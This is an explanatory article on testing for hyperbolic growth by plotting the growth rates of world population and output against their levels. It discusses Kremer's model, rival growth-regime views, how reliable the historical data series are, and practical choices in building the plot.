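# Plotting growth rate against output level to test for hyperbolic growth

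## Hyperbolic growth and the idea behind the plot

In hyperbolic growth, a quantity grows faster as it gets larger, so steeply that it would reach infinity at a finite date if nothing interrupted it. Economists and demographers mostly discuss it in connection with world population and gross world product (GWP), the world economy's total annual output, corrected for inflation. Both grew slowly for most of human history and then much faster in the last few centuries. A scatter plot offers a simple test of whether one law describes both periods. It plots the size of the population or economy on the horizontal axis and its growth rate on the vertical axis, to show whether the growth rate rises with size, and how.

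The size is the level. The growth rate is the proportional change per year, which for two dated estimates is the natural logarithm of later over earlier, divided by the years between. The economist Michael Kremer, in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), lists 900 million people in 1800 and 1,200 million in 1850. The growth rate over that half-century is therefore ln(1200/900)/50, or about 0.58 percent a year. By the 1960s, starting from 3 billion people, it was 2 percent. So a population 3.4 times as large was growing about 3.5 times as fast, which is the kind of match that first made people suspect a law. (Other pairs of dates in the same table match much less well.)

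Exponential growth is growth at a constant percentage rate. A population growing at 1 percent a year doubles about every 69 years, whether it numbers a million or a billion. In everyday speech "exponential" often means "faster and faster", which is confusing here because the yearly additions get bigger but the growth rate stays the same.

### The growth equation

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, writes the general law in a form that covers both kinds of growth:

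g = s·y^B

Here g is the growth rate, y is the level and s is a positive constant that sets the overall pace. B is the scale exponent, the percentage by which the growth rate rises when the level rises by one percent.

If B is 0, then y^B equals 1 at every level and g equals s. Growth is then exponential, and the points on the plot form a horizontal line. If B is 1, the growth rate is proportional to the level, so doubling the level doubles the growth rate, and the points lie on a straight line through the origin. Values between 0 and 1 give a curve that rises but gets less steep. When B is 0.5, the level has to quadruple for the growth rate to double.

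To see where the infinity comes from, one has to solve the equation. The growth rate is the yearly change dy/dt divided by y, so the law amounts to dy/dt = s·y^(1+B). Collecting the y terms on one side and integrating from a starting level y₀ gives, for any B above 0,

y^(−B) = y₀^(−B) − s·B·t

The right side falls by the same amount every year. After y₀^(−B)/(s·B) years it reaches zero, and y^(−B) can only be zero if y is infinite. Since s·y₀^B is just the growth rate at the start, g₀, the waiting time simplifies to

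t_c = 1/(B·g₀)

A strictly hyperbolic population (B = 1) currently growing at 2 percent a year would become infinite in 50 years. With B = 0.5 and the same current growth rate, it would take 100 years. As B approaches 0, this date, t_c, moves later without limit, and when B = 0 there is no such date. The solution can be rearranged as y = [s·B·(t_c − t)]^(−1/B), which is a hyperbola when B = 1, hence the name hyperbolic growth.

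A small example shows the same thing without calculus. Take a population of 100 million, growing at first by 0.1 percent a year.

| | B = 0 | B = 0.5 | B = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years to reach 200 million | 693 | 586 | 500 |
| Years from there to 400 million | 693 | 414 | 250 |
| Years from there to 800 million | 693 | 293 | 125 |
| Years from there to 1.6 billion | 693 | 207 | 63 |
| Growth rate at 1.6 billion, per year | 0.1% | 0.4% | 1.6% |
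| Years from the start to infinity | never | 2,000 | 1,000 |

Each doubling takes 2^(−B) times as long as the one before. For any B above 0, that factor is less than one, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time, just as 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on add up to 1. A smaller positive B makes that time longer, but it is still finite.

However, accelerating growth does not by itself imply a date at which the level becomes infinite. Roodman points to an earlier model by the demographer Ronald Lee, in which growth rates depend on the logarithms of the levels. Growth in that model can accelerate forever without the level reaching infinity in finite time. The singularity comes from the power law, and scattered historical points may well not distinguish a power law from a relationship with slightly weaker acceleration. Since the number of people cannot become infinite, the power law must stop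 holding by the date of the singularity.

### Where the plot comes from

In November 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, whom Kremer describes as electrical engineers, published *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026* in *Science*. In the textbook biological model, crowding lowers the growth rate as a population grows. The three engineers suggested that a larger human population might instead grow faster, because people communicate and can work together against nature. They fitted the solved form of the law by least squares to 24 estimates of world population covering roughly two thousand years. Their fit corresponds to a B of about 1.01, with population reaching infinity in late 2026, give or take five and a half years. They chose the precise day as a joke, because it was von Foerster's birthday, as the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026) in *Scientists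 predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*. World population was some 8 billion when that day passed.

Roodman notes that a theory of exponential growth can ignore interactions between people, because if two groups each grow at 1 percent a year, their total also grows at 1 percent, even if the groups have no contact. A theory of hyperbolic growth has to include interactions, because if a population with B = 1 is split into two isolated halves, each half grows at half the old rate. Something must pass between people that makes the larger population grow faster, and the obvious candidate is the copying of useful ideas.

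The 1960 paper plotted population against the number of years left until doomsday, both on logarithmic scales. A hyperbolic series forms a straight line on this graph only if the analyst has picked the right doomsday. Kremer's first figure avoids this problem by plotting the growth rate of population against its level, so no date appears on either axis. The points start near the origin, rise roughly along a line, and flatten at the right-hand edge, after 1960. His regressions support a rough proportionality between growth rate and population for most of history.

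Later authors applied the idea to output. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, plotted the growth rate of world product against its level. He conceded that this graph looks noisier than one drawn against time, but valued it because it needs no arbitrary reference date. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* includes a similar plot that uses the doubling time of gross world product instead of its growth rate.

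### Kremer's reason for expecting a line

Von Foerster and his colleagues presented a curve and hinted that cooperation might explain it. Kremer supplied an economic model that needs only three assumptions.

He starts with production. Output Y depends on technology A, population p and land. Land is fixed, so he sets it equal to one, which leaves

Y = A·p^α

with α between 0 and 1. More people produce more, but less than proportionally, because they crowd onto the same land. Income per person is Y/p = A·p^(α−1), which falls when population rises and technology stands still.

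Next comes Malthusian adjustment: population grows when income is above subsistence and shrinks when it is below. In the simple version of the model this happens instantly, so income never leaves the subsistence level, ȳ. Setting A·p^(α−1) equal to ȳ and solving for p gives

p = (A/ȳ)^(1/(1−α))

Technology determines how many people the land can support. Taking logarithms and differentiating shows that population grows 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology. If α is two-thirds, a 1 percent improvement in technology supports about 3 percent more people, and income per person stays the same.

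The last assumption is that each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many others there are, and that an invention costs the same to make whether ten people use it or ten million. Economists call technology nonrival because one farmer's use of a better plough design takes nothing away from another's. Twice as many people therefore produce twice as many inventions, each of them available to everyone. Technology then grows at the rate r·p, where r is the research productivity of one person. (Kremer uses g for r, but here that could be confused with the growth rate.)

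Putting the pieces together, the growth rate of population is

g = r·p/(1−α)

This is the general law with B = 1 and s = r/(1−α). If technology instead improved at a constant rate independent of population, the second step would still hold, but population would grow exponentially and the plot would be flat. Kremer tests against this null hypothesis.

The derivation applies to the world as a whole, or to any region sealed off from the rest, but not to countries that trade ideas, so a plot of national growth rates against national populations would not test it. Kremer's example is Belgium, which had fewer people than Zaire but was rich because it could use technology invented elsewhere. The exponent of exactly 1 depends on how inventions build on one another. Kremer first assumes that each invention raises technology by a fixed proportion. If each one adds a fixed absolute amount instead, the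 growth rate is proportional to p^α, roughly the two-thirds power of population. That is still hyperbolic growth, so a scale exponent below 1 is consistent with the basic argument.

A more serious problem is that the same line on the plot could arise without any effect from population. If better technology made further advances easy enough, technological growth would accelerate on its own and cause population growth to accelerate too. Kremer rejects this explanation because, to match the historical pattern, a doubling of technology would have to multiply its growth rate by eight. Technology roughly doubled in the decades after the Second World War without any such increase in its growth rate. The effect of technology on its own growth could have been strong once and weakened since. Kremer grants that the time series cannot rule this out, but he finds it less plausible than a model in which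 research needs people.

### One law or a few regimes

The rival view is that history falls into a small number of growth regimes, each with its own roughly constant average rate, and that the rate changes only when one regime gives way to another. Hanson's preferred version has three regimes for the human economy: hunting, with output doubling about every 224,000 years; farming, with output doubling about every 909 years; and industry, which is still in a long transition toward a doubling time of about 6 years. Within a regime B is 0, so the plot looks like a staircase with flat steps, whereas Kremer's model produces a ramp. Both rise from left to right, so a positive correlation between growth rate and output level cannot distinguish them. Scale may matter in the regime view too, since Hanson suggests that a new way of growing might become possible only once the economy has reached a certain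 size.

The choice between these views matters for growth theory. Many models in which research drives growth imply that a larger population brings faster technical progress, and Kremer observes that economists typically dismissed this implication as empirically undesirable. If growth has accelerated smoothly since prehistory, the implication counts in the models' favor. Roodman goes further and argues that acceleration is easy to explain, because once every input to production can respond to output, standard models almost never settle into steady growth unless the modeler assumes it at the outset. If growth instead rose in steps, theorists have to explain what set off the farming and industrial transitions and why so little changed in between.

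In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) found very little empirical support for hyperbolic growth. He judged a one-off transition around the Industrial Revolution to be at least as consistent with the evidence, and he considers most of the data for earlier periods extremely unreliable. One reader objected in the comments that a continuous law needs fewer parameters, and that bad data should make people favor the simpler hypothesis. Part of the disagreement is therefore about which hypothesis to start from when the data are poor, and better plotting will not resolve it.

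The two pictures also lead to different forecasts. If a continuous law governed growth until recently, today's fairly steady growth is the anomaly, and renewed acceleration would be a return to the earlier pattern. If the industrial take-off was a single event, there is much less reason to expect another. But the staircase picture does not necessarily imply a cautious forecast, because a world that has changed regimes before might do so again, as Karnofsky's *A note on historical economic growth* points out. Hanson's extrapolation from past transitions gives a next regime in which output doubles in a matter of weeks.

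The literature discusses artificial intelligence as a possible cause of the next acceleration. In Kremer's model, more output meant more people, and more people meant more ideas. That loop weakened over the last century or so, when, as Roodman put it in a post for the funder Open Philanthropy, families in most of the world began having fewer children while living standards rose. Tom Davidson's report for Coefficient Giving, *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth*, describes how AI might restore it. If machines can replace workers well enough, output can go into building more machines, which produce more output without waiting for the population to grow. Part of that case is theoretical and would hold even if growth rates had risen in separate steps. The historical part, that feedback of this kind has already driven thousands of years of accelerating growth, depends on growth rates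 having risen continuously.

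## Choosing a population or output series

The first step in drawing the plot is to choose a series of dated estimates of either world population or GWP. Most countries held no modern census until the nineteenth century, so the early part of every long series is a reconstruction. The people who made these series had to make assumptions about how populations and economies grow, and some of their assumptions come very close to the question the plot is meant to answer.

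### Population or output

Population suits Kremer's model best, since his equation links the growth rate of population to the number of people. There are also more early estimates of population than of output. Kremer's population table has 22 entries up to the year 1500. The economic historian Angus Maddison, whose figures dominate research on long-run output, gives three for the same period (AD 1, 1000 and 1500).

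Output is closer than population to the economic claim that a larger economy can put more resources into the things that make it grow. Roodman prefers GWP for this reason. Societies can reinvest part of their output in tools, skills and knowledge, but in a model that contains only population, people are the only source of more people. Output is also less affected by the recent fall in birth rates, which slows population growth even where the economy keeps expanding.

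For most of history, though, population and GWP give nearly the same plot, because early GWP is population multiplied by an assumed income. Roodman's GWP for 10,000 BC is $1.6 billion, which is 4 million people times $400 a year, his figure for subsistence income. By AD 1, the population in his source has grown to 170 million, more than 42 times as many. Maddison's income per head for that year is $467, only 17 percent above the assumed starting value. Measured in logarithms, about 96 percent of the growth in output between those dates is population growth. The other 4 percent is growth in income per head, which depends on the assumed $400. An analyst who chooses GWP therefore still needs to know where the population figures came from.

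### Who made the population estimates

For dates before 10,000 BC, Kremer and Roodman both use figures that the ecologist Edward Deevey published in *Scientific American* in 1960: 125,000 people in one million BC, 1 million in 300,000 BC and 3.34 million in 25,000 BC. Deevey multiplied an inhabited area by a population density, using 85 million square kilometers and 0.012 people per square kilometer for 300,000 BC.

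Birchenall (2007), in *Population and Technology*, objects that Deevey assumed both the area people occupied and their density within it kept rising, so in Birchenall's view the series accelerates by construction. Two rising factors don't necessarily make the growth rate rise, since population would grow at a constant rate if each factor did. But the acceleration does depend entirely on the areas and densities Deevey chose, and there are reasons to doubt them. Groups of hunter-gatherers often died out and others recolonized their land. Archaeologists find population explosions more easily than crashes. Hunter-gatherers in temperate regions also seem to have lived less densely than those in the tropics, so expansion may have lowered average density. Deevey later called his treatment "not very professional." Birchenall adds that three constant growth rates fit the data remarkably well: 0.0004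 percent a year until 10,000 years ago, 0.05 percent until 300 years ago and 0.7 percent since.

The alternatives are not obviously better. Hanson dismissed Deevey's numbers as old speculation and preferred two later estimates. One, by Kenneth Weiss, was 500,000 people between one million and half a million BC. Roodman found that it does not follow from Weiss's own inputs, since 34.5 million square kilometers at 0.28 people per square kilometer gives 9.65 million. When Roodman wrote to him, Weiss quickly assumed that his paper contained an error. The other estimate, 20,000 people two million years ago, comes from genetic evidence about the ancestors of living people, and those ancestors may have been only part of the population at the time. Roodman therefore keeps Deevey's figures, but he mildly prefers results that leave out everything before 10,000 BC.

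The usual source for 10,000 BC to 1900 is the *Atlas of World Population History* (1978) by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. McEvedy was a psychiatrist who also wrote historical atlases for general readers. For dates after 200 BC, they added up other authors' regional estimates, which draw on records such as Roman and Chinese censuses. For earlier dates, they relied only on archaeology and anthropology. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel reports that, as far as he can tell, Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BC all derive from a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. Seven of the 37 points in Kremer's main regression start in that period, which includes the spread of farming, one of the two transitions on which the regime view depends.

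The later figures are also unreliable. Guinnane (2021), in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*, went through the atlas country by country. McEvedy and Jones admit in the atlas that almost no data exist for Germany before the late Middle Ages. For Burma, the quantitative record begins with a count of houses in 1783, yet the atlas gives populations back to 400 BC. Guinnane infers that they filled such gaps by working backward from the first census, guessing how many people a certain kind of economy could support, or giving places they thought similar the same growth rate, as they did for 35 percent of countries between AD 1 and 1000. They also preferred smooth curves, and defended their world total for AD 1 on the grounds that it fit better on the "exponentially rising curve that everyone agrees best describes mankind's population growth." A growth rate calculated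 from that total therefore partly reflects the curve they assumed.

Kremer worried more about bias from the beliefs of the people who built the data than about random error, which would tend to hide a relationship between growth and population. He argues that McEvedy and Jones did not share his theory. To the extent that their text reveals a theory, it is that population rose after major inventions such as farming and then leveled off until the next round. And if they filled any gaps by assuming a constant growth rate between known dates, that would favor exponential growth over his model.

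This is a good answer to the charge that McEvedy and Jones built Kremer's law into their figures. It is a weaker defense of the figures, because their belief that inventions are followed by leveling off is more or less the regime view. If their series has flat steps, the steps may come from that belief and should not count as independent evidence for regimes. Their preference for smooth curves also does not always work against Kremer. It helped lead them to a low total for AD 1, which makes growth slower before that date and faster after it.

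A newer option is HYDE, the History Database of the Global Environment, which Dutch researchers built for the study of land use and climate. For dates before 1950, Klein Goldewijk, Beusen and colleagues (2017), in *Anthropogenic land use estimates for the Holocene*, took most of their population figures from McEvedy and Jones, Maddison and the demographer Massimo Livi-Bacci. Newberry, in *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history?*, calls HYDE essentially identical to the atlas apart from its modern figures and some regional supplements, and slightly prefers it. However, the early world totals are not that close (all figures are in millions):

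| | McEvedy and Jones, as listed by Kremer | HYDE | HYDE error range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC | 4 | 4.4 | under 0.01 to 8.9 |
| 5000 BC | 5 | 19 | 2 to 36 |
| AD 1 | 170 | 232 | 58 to 406 |
| 1700 | 610 | 592 | 444 to 740 |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 1,643 | 1,561 to 1,725 |

The gap at 5000 BC is large enough to change the plot. With the atlas figures, population grows by 0.0045 percent a year before 5000 BC and by 0.07 percent a year from then until AD 1, about sixteen times as fast. With HYDE's figures, the two rates are 0.03 and 0.05 percent, so the growth rate less than doubles.

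Roodman summarizes HYDE's error ranges as plus or minus 100 percent in 10,000 BC, 75 percent in AD 1 and 25 percent in 1700. (Klein Goldewijk and colleagues put the first at 95 percent in their discussion of uncertainty.) The ranges rest partly on the researchers' judgment and have no stated probability. At plus or minus 100 percent, the lower bound is zero people, and a growth rate from zero is undefined. Roodman uses the ranges as weights, so his most ancient observations count a third as much as modern ones. HYDE 3.3 has replaced the 2017 edition and runs to 2023, according to Baselight's *History Database Of The Global Environment*, so it helps to record which edition a plot uses.

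### Who made the output estimates

Maddison's estimates of output start in AD 1. He too relied heavily on McEvedy and Jones for population before 1500. By Guinnane's count, he changed 23 percent of their figures for the year 1000 and 40 percent of those for 1500. Maddison also had to assume some of the growth in income. In one set of assumptions he favored for 1500 to 1820, income per head stayed constant in Asia and Africa, grew by 0.1 percent a year in Latin America and Eastern Europe, and grew by 0.2 percent a year in Western Europe.

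The economist Brad De Long's 1998 GWP series goes back further, to one million BC. *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.-Present* (Equitable Growth, 2014) reprints the paper containing it. Roodman notes in his post for Open Philanthropy that Hanson relied mainly on De Long's numbers for his growth regimes. AI Impacts also used them for its plot.

De Long took his population figures from Kremer. To estimate income, he compared world income per head with population growth between the early nineteenth century and the Second World War. Each extra percentage point of annual population growth was associated with $1,165 more income per head, which De Long interpreted as Malthusian adjustment. He acknowledged that, lacking data, "we can make data up out of thin air," and used this relationship to infer incomes before 1820 from Kremer's population growth rates.

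De Long's output estimates depend directly on the growth rate of population. An extra 0.1 percentage points of population growth adds about $117 to income per head, more than a quarter of the $404 that his method gives for AD 1. Whenever population growth speeds up in Kremer's data, De Long's estimate of income per head rises, so his output series grows faster than population. An upward slope in this series before 1820 cannot confirm Kremer's result, because De Long computed the series from Kremer's data.

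Roodman also objects that De Long's relationship comes from a period when incomes were rising above subsistence, and may not hold for the long period when they stayed near it. He adds that the method's estimates conflict with the figures Maddison later published. De Long's formula has income rising from $404 in AD 1 to $494 in 1000 and $512 in 1500, while Maddison has it falling from $467 to $453 and then rising to $566. Maddison's figures are reconstructions too, so the mismatch is not a clear failure of De Long's method. De Long does offer outside evidence that early incomes were low. Burials suggest that men in preindustrial societies averaged about 63 inches in height, compared with 69 today, with no consistent trend between the invention of farming and the coming of industry. That supports a roughly flat income near subsistence, but it is much weaker evidence for the small ups and downs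 that his formula produces.

De Long's output series has three versions, which can give quite different plots. His preferred version multiplies output per head since 1800 by an extra factor of four, because about three-quarters of world spending now goes on commodities that did not exist then. This adds about 0.7 percentage points a year to growth over the two centuries after 1800 and nothing before, which puts a jump in the plot almost exactly where the regime view places one. Roodman rejects the adjustment because goods also improved in quality and variety before 1800. De Long's "ex-Nordhaus" version leaves it out. The name refers to the economist William Nordhaus, who argued that standard measures miss the value of new goods. Newberry considers this version the most accurate, and AI Impacts uses it. The third version holds income per head constant before 1500, so its early growth rates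 are those of population.

Roodman's series starts from Maddison's figures for income per person and the $400 for 10,000 BC. Between these dates, he assumes that the logarithm of income per person moved in proportion to the logarithm of population. From 10,000 BC to AD 1, this makes output grow about 1.04 times as fast as population at every date, so the early output points are little more than rescaled population points. The assumption also makes world income per person fall across the Black Death, when European incomes probably rose. With both series ending in 2000, Roodman estimates a scale exponent of 0.60 from his figures and 0.52 from De Long's. The two series use much the same population figures, so the difference mostly reflects the income assumptions.

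### How interpolation creates plateaus

Exponential interpolation fills the gap between two estimates by assuming a constant growth rate. On the plot this produces a horizontal row of points, even if the actual growth rate varied.

The strictly hyperbolic population in the earlier doubling table grows from 100 million to 400 million in 750 years, and to 1.6 billion about 188 years later. A historian who knows only these three levels, and interpolates at a constant growth rate between them, will estimate growth at 0.18 percent a year throughout the first period and 0.74 percent throughout the second. The plot will then have two flat steps with a fourfold jump between them, which looks like clear evidence of two growth regimes, even though the true growth rate climbed continuously from 0.1 to 1.6 percent.

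Straight-line interpolation causes a different error. It adds the same number of people in every period, so the growth rate falls as the level rises. Guinnane finds this pattern in the atlas's figures for Austria, where population increases by 250,000 every 50 years from 1650 to 1800.

Assumed growth rates are common in these sources. The demographer John Durand graded the economist Colin Clark's population estimates from A to D, and Newberry reports that most received a D, meaning that they rest on an assumed growth rate instead of data for the time and place. Roodman avoids HYDE's population series for a related reason. He sees its main contribution as interpolating older estimates to evenly spaced dates and a fine geographic grid. This helps climate models, which need a value everywhere, but a growth regression would count the interpolated points as extra data even though they add no information.

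### Why agreement among the series is weak evidence

Roodman notes that published world totals for the same date rarely differ by more than 30 percent. Kremer repeated his regression with three other series and found a positive slope each time. In his main data, growth rises by 0.52 percentage points for each additional billion people. The slope is also 0.52 with Deevey's series, 0.50 with Clark's, and 0.82 with Durand's, though the last is based on only five observations.

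This would be strong support if the authors had worked independently. Averaging four independent estimates, each with a typical error of 40 percent, would cut the error to about 20 percent. If three authors had copied the fourth, the average would be no better than the original guess. The actual population series fall between these two cases, probably nearer to copying. McEvedy and Jones drew on Clark and Durand, Livi-Bacci took his early figures from the demographer Jean-Noël Biraben, and Maddison and HYDE both drew on McEvedy and Jones. Guinnane points out that McEvedy and Jones said their totals agreed with earlier ones largely by construction.

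Caldwell and Schindlmayr (2002), in *Historical Population Estimates*, trace the consensus on growth since 1650 to Walter Willcox, whose figures later authors modified and the United Nations endorsed. Willcox wanted to show that population grew in the seventeenth century as evidence of the worldwide impact of European expansion. Caldwell and Schindlmayr think this probably made him too ready to accept estimates with little basis. They have little hope that anyone will establish reliable figures, especially for dates before the eighteenth century.

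Disagreement between estimates is more informative than agreement. In a comparison by the U.S. Census Bureau, estimates of world population in 1750 range from 629 to 961 million. Because the estimates share sources, the true uncertainty may well be wider. Klein Goldewijk and colleagues evidently thought so for AD 1, because they set an error range of 75 percent even though the published estimates they found lie between 27 percent below and 42 percent above their own. Genetics and archaeology could in principle provide an independent check, but Newberry judges that neither yet yields a usable world series, since genetic methods are too imprecise and archaeological remains decay and cover only some regions well.

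### A checklist for judging a series

- Find out who first made each early estimate, and treat all the series that copy it as one source.
- Separate the dates that have an estimate behind them from those that someone interpolated, and plot only the former.
- Look for what the maker assumed about growth. If the assumption alone would produce a slope or a plateau, that feature of the plot is not evidence.
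- With GWP, split output into population and income, and check whether the maker inferred income from population.
- Take both ends of each growth rate from the same source. Combining Deevey's 3.34 million for 25,000 BC with the atlas's 4 million for 10,000 BC would give growth of 0.0012 percent a year. Kremer used Deevey at both ends and got 0.0031 percent.
- Draw the plot again with a series that disagrees, such as HYDE at its benchmark dates in place of McEvedy and Jones, and see which features remain.

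## Turning the series into points on the plot

Each pair of consecutive dates in a series of estimates gives one point. Kremer's table has 38 dates, from one million BC to 1990, so it gives 37 points. A point's height is the growth rate between its two dates. For example, population in the table rises from 5 million in 5000 BC to 7 million in 4000 BC. The natural logarithm of 7/5 is 0.336, and dividing it by 1,000 years gives a growth rate of 0.034 percent a year.

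The point's horizontal position is the level. Population rose from 5 million to 7 million over that millennium, so we could use the level at the start, at the end or somewhere in between. The table below covers thirteen of Kremer's intervals. The "matching level" is the one that corresponds to the average growth rate if B is 1, as explained after the table.

| Interval | Start (millions) | End (millions) | Growth rate (% a year) | Matching level (millions) | Doubling time at that rate (years) |
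|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000–5000 BC | 4 | 5 | 0.0045 | 4.5 | 15,500 |
| 5000–4000 BC | 5 | 7 | 0.034 | 5.9 | 2,060 |
| 1000–500 BC | 50 | 100 | 0.139 | 69 | 500 |
| AD 200–400 | 190 | 190 | 0 | 190 | none |
| 1000–1100 | 265 | 320 | 0.189 | 291 | 368 |
| 1300–1400 | 360 | 350 | −0.028 | 355 | none |
| 1500–1600 | 425 | 545 | 0.249 | 480 | 279 |
| 1700–1750 | 610 | 720 | 0.332 | 662 | 209 |
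| 1800–1850 | 900 | 1,200 | 0.575 | 1,036 | 120 |
| 1875–1900 | 1,325 | 1,625 | 0.816 | 1,465 | 85 |
| 1920–1930 | 1,813 | 1,987 | 0.916 | 1,897 | 76 |
| 1960–1970 | 3,019 | 3,693 | 2.015 | 3,333 | 34 |
| 1980–1990 | 4,450 | 5,333 | 1.810 | 4,865 | 38 |

The logarithm matters over long intervals. A simpler formula divides the total percentage increase by the number of years, which ignores compounding. The error is small over a decade, but for 1800 to 1990 this formula gives 2.6 percent a year, when the true average was 0.94 percent. Drozd-Rzoska, Sojecka and Rzoska (2025), in *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene*, set out both formulas and use the logarithmic one.

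The populations Kremer lists for 1900 and 1920 imply growth of 0.55 percent a year, but the growth rate he lists for 1900 is 0.83 percent. His 1900 population comes from McEvedy and Jones and his 1920 population from the United Nations, so part of the difference between the two populations comes from the change of source. Kremer avoided this problem by using McEvedy and Jones's own growth rate for 1900 to 1925.

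Shifted dates can also distort growth rates. There was no year 0, so 200 BC to AD 1 is 200 years. Kremer counts 201, which is harmless, but a larger shift matters. For *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (1999), the economist Charles Jones used Kremer's series in a model with 25-year steps. According to the paper's data file, he therefore entered the 1990 population as the population in 2000. This lowers annual growth since 1900 from 1.32 to 1.19 percent.

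Short intervals follow changes in growth more closely than long ones, but they also magnify errors in the estimates. Suppose the true population in 1875 was 1,350 million instead of 1,325 million, a difference of less than 2 percent. Growth from 1850 to 1875 would then be 0.47 percent a year instead of 0.40, and growth from 1875 to 1900 would be 0.74 percent instead of 0.82. An error in one estimate moves two neighboring points in opposite directions, so a zigzag on the plot may just be the result of that error.

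Drawing a curve through the estimates and measuring its slope can reduce the zigzags. Nielsen (2016), in *Puzzling properties of the historical growth rate of income per capita explained*, calculated growth rates this way, from interpolated gradients. But neighboring points then share data, and a real jump spreads over several of them.

### Choosing the level for each interval

Kremer plots each growth rate against the population at the start of the interval. This is simple, but under his theory the starting population is too low, because population rose during the interval and the growth rate rose with it.

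If B is 1, the growth rate at every moment is s·y, and 1/y falls by s each year. Over an interval of T years that starts at y₀ and ends at y₁,

1/y₀ − 1/y₁ = s·T

The average growth rate over the interval is ln(y₁/y₀)/T. Solving the first equation for T and substituting gives

average growth rate = s · y₀·y₁·ln(y₁/y₀)/(y₁ − y₀)

The law makes the growth rate s times the level, so the average rate belongs to the level

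y* = y₀·y₁·ln(y₁/y₀)/(y₁ − y₀)

This is the matching level in the table. For 5000 to 4000 BC it is 5 × 7 × 0.336/2, or 5.9 million.

When a population doubles, y₁ is 2y₀ and the formula reduces to 2·ln 2·y₀, or about 1.39 times the starting level. Dividing the growth rate by the starting level therefore overstates the slope by 39 percent. The error depends on how much the population grew, not on how long it took. It is 5 percent when the population grows by a tenth and 85 percent when it quadruples.

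The error is larger still from 1800 to 1990, when population rose from 0.9 to 5.33 billion at an average of 0.94 percent a year. Dividing that rate by the starting level gives a slope of 1.04 percentage points per billion people, while dividing it by the matching level of 1.93 billion gives 0.49.

This explains an odd pair of results in Kremer's paper. The slope is 0.52 in his full sample but 1.11 in a check that uses only evenly spaced dates, with ten intervals of about 200 years starting in 200 BC and one of 190 years starting in 1800. Kremer says a higher coefficient is to be expected because the growth rate has more time to rise during a longer interval.

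He was right, and the correction accounts for nearly all of the gap. Repeating the evenly spaced regression with matching levels instead of starting levels lowers the slope from 1.11 to 0.51. The same change lowers the full-sample slope only from 0.52 to 0.48, because most of its modern intervals are a decade long and population grew by at most about 22 percent in any of those decades. Kremer adds that an earlier version of his paper derived predictions for uneven intervals and found results similar to those from his simpler regressions.

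It might seem circular to test for hyperbolic growth with a formula that assumes B is 1. For any other positive B, the same steps give

y* = [B·ln(y₁/y₀)/(y₀^(−B) − y₁^(−B))]^(1/B)

As B approaches 0, this approaches the geometric mean of the two levels, √(y₀·y₁). For a doubling, the geometric mean is 1.41 times the starting level, compared with 1.39 when B is 1, so the assumed value of B hardly matters. It matters more for 1800 to 1990, where the geometric mean is 2.19 billion, compared with 1.93 billion when B is 1. This is a good reason to avoid such long intervals. If growth was exponential, all the points have the same height, so moving them sideways leaves the line flat.

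The starting level still has the advantage that it does not depend on what happened during the interval, whereas the matching level includes the population at the end. If growth in one century is high by chance, using the matching level moves that century's point both up and to the right, which tilts the plot slightly toward hyperbolic growth. Errors in the starting estimate have the opposite effect. As Kremer points out, an estimate that is too low makes the calculated growth over the next interval too high, so small populations seem to have grown fast. A level midway between the two ends largely avoids this second problem if the errors at both ends are of similar size. It would be sensible to draw the plot both ways and distrust any feature that appears in only one version.

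Roodman points out that a shock early in an interval changes the level from which output grows for the rest of it, so a model that holds for five-year steps does not hold in the same form for ten-year steps. The matching level corrects for the smooth rise within an interval, but not for shocks.

### Linear and logarithmic axes

Kremer's figure has linear axes, which crowd the early points together because population was small for so long. Of his 37 points, 24 have starting levels of 545 million or less, including every interval that starts in or before 1650. These 24 all fall in the leftmost eighth of the chart, which ends at the 1980 level of 4.45 billion, and their growth rates are less than an eighth of the 1960s peak. About a million years of history therefore occupies roughly one sixty-fourth of the chart, in the bottom left corner, and most of what a reader can see happened after 1700.

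Logarithmic axes spread these points out. Taking logarithms of both sides of g = s·y^B gives

ln g = ln s + B·ln y

Every hyperbolic law, whatever its exponent, is now a straight line with slope B. Drozd-Rzoska and colleagues use this version to plot the past 12,000 years. It helps to give a factor of ten the same length on both axes, so that a line with B = 1 rises at 45 degrees.

The drawback of logarithmic axes is that they make the least reliable estimates much more prominent. The step from 4 to 5 million people takes up as much width as the step from 4 to 5 billion, and a change in growth from 0.005 to 0.01 percent a year looks as large as a change from 1 to 2 percent.

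Logarithmic axes also cannot show growth rates of zero or below. Kremer's table has three intervals with zero growth (200–400, 1200–1300 and 1600–1650) and one with negative growth (1300–1400). Plotting software often drops such points without warning, which biases the plot. From AD 200 to 1650, population grew by an average of 0.073 percent a year. Without those four intervals the average is 0.108 percent, about one and a half times as high.

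It is probably best to draw the four points in a narrow strip below the main chart, at their correct levels, with a linear scale that runs through zero. Another option is to merge intervals until the net growth is positive. Treating 1200 to 1500 as one interval gives 0.055 percent a year, and treating 1600 to 1700 as one gives 0.11 percent. Merging preserves the average but hides the fourteenth-century decline, so the chart should include a note listing the merged intervals.

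Adding a small constant to every growth rate is a bad idea. The constant would have to be at least about 0.03 percentage points to make the 1300–1400 point positive. That would multiply the growth rate for 10,000 to 5000 BC by almost eight while leaving the modern rates nearly unchanged, and the slope of the line would depend heavily on the constant.

### Doubling times

Some authors plot doubling times instead of growth rates. "Doubles every 500 years" is easier to picture than "grows by 0.139 percent a year." At a constant growth rate g, the doubling time is ln 2/g, or about 0.69/g, which is the formula used for the last column of the table. On logarithmic axes, a plot of doubling time against level is the growth-rate plot turned upside down, so it contains the same information.

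The starting-level problem also affects doubling times. Under hyperbolic growth, output doubles sooner than the starting growth rate implies, because growth speeds up during the doubling.

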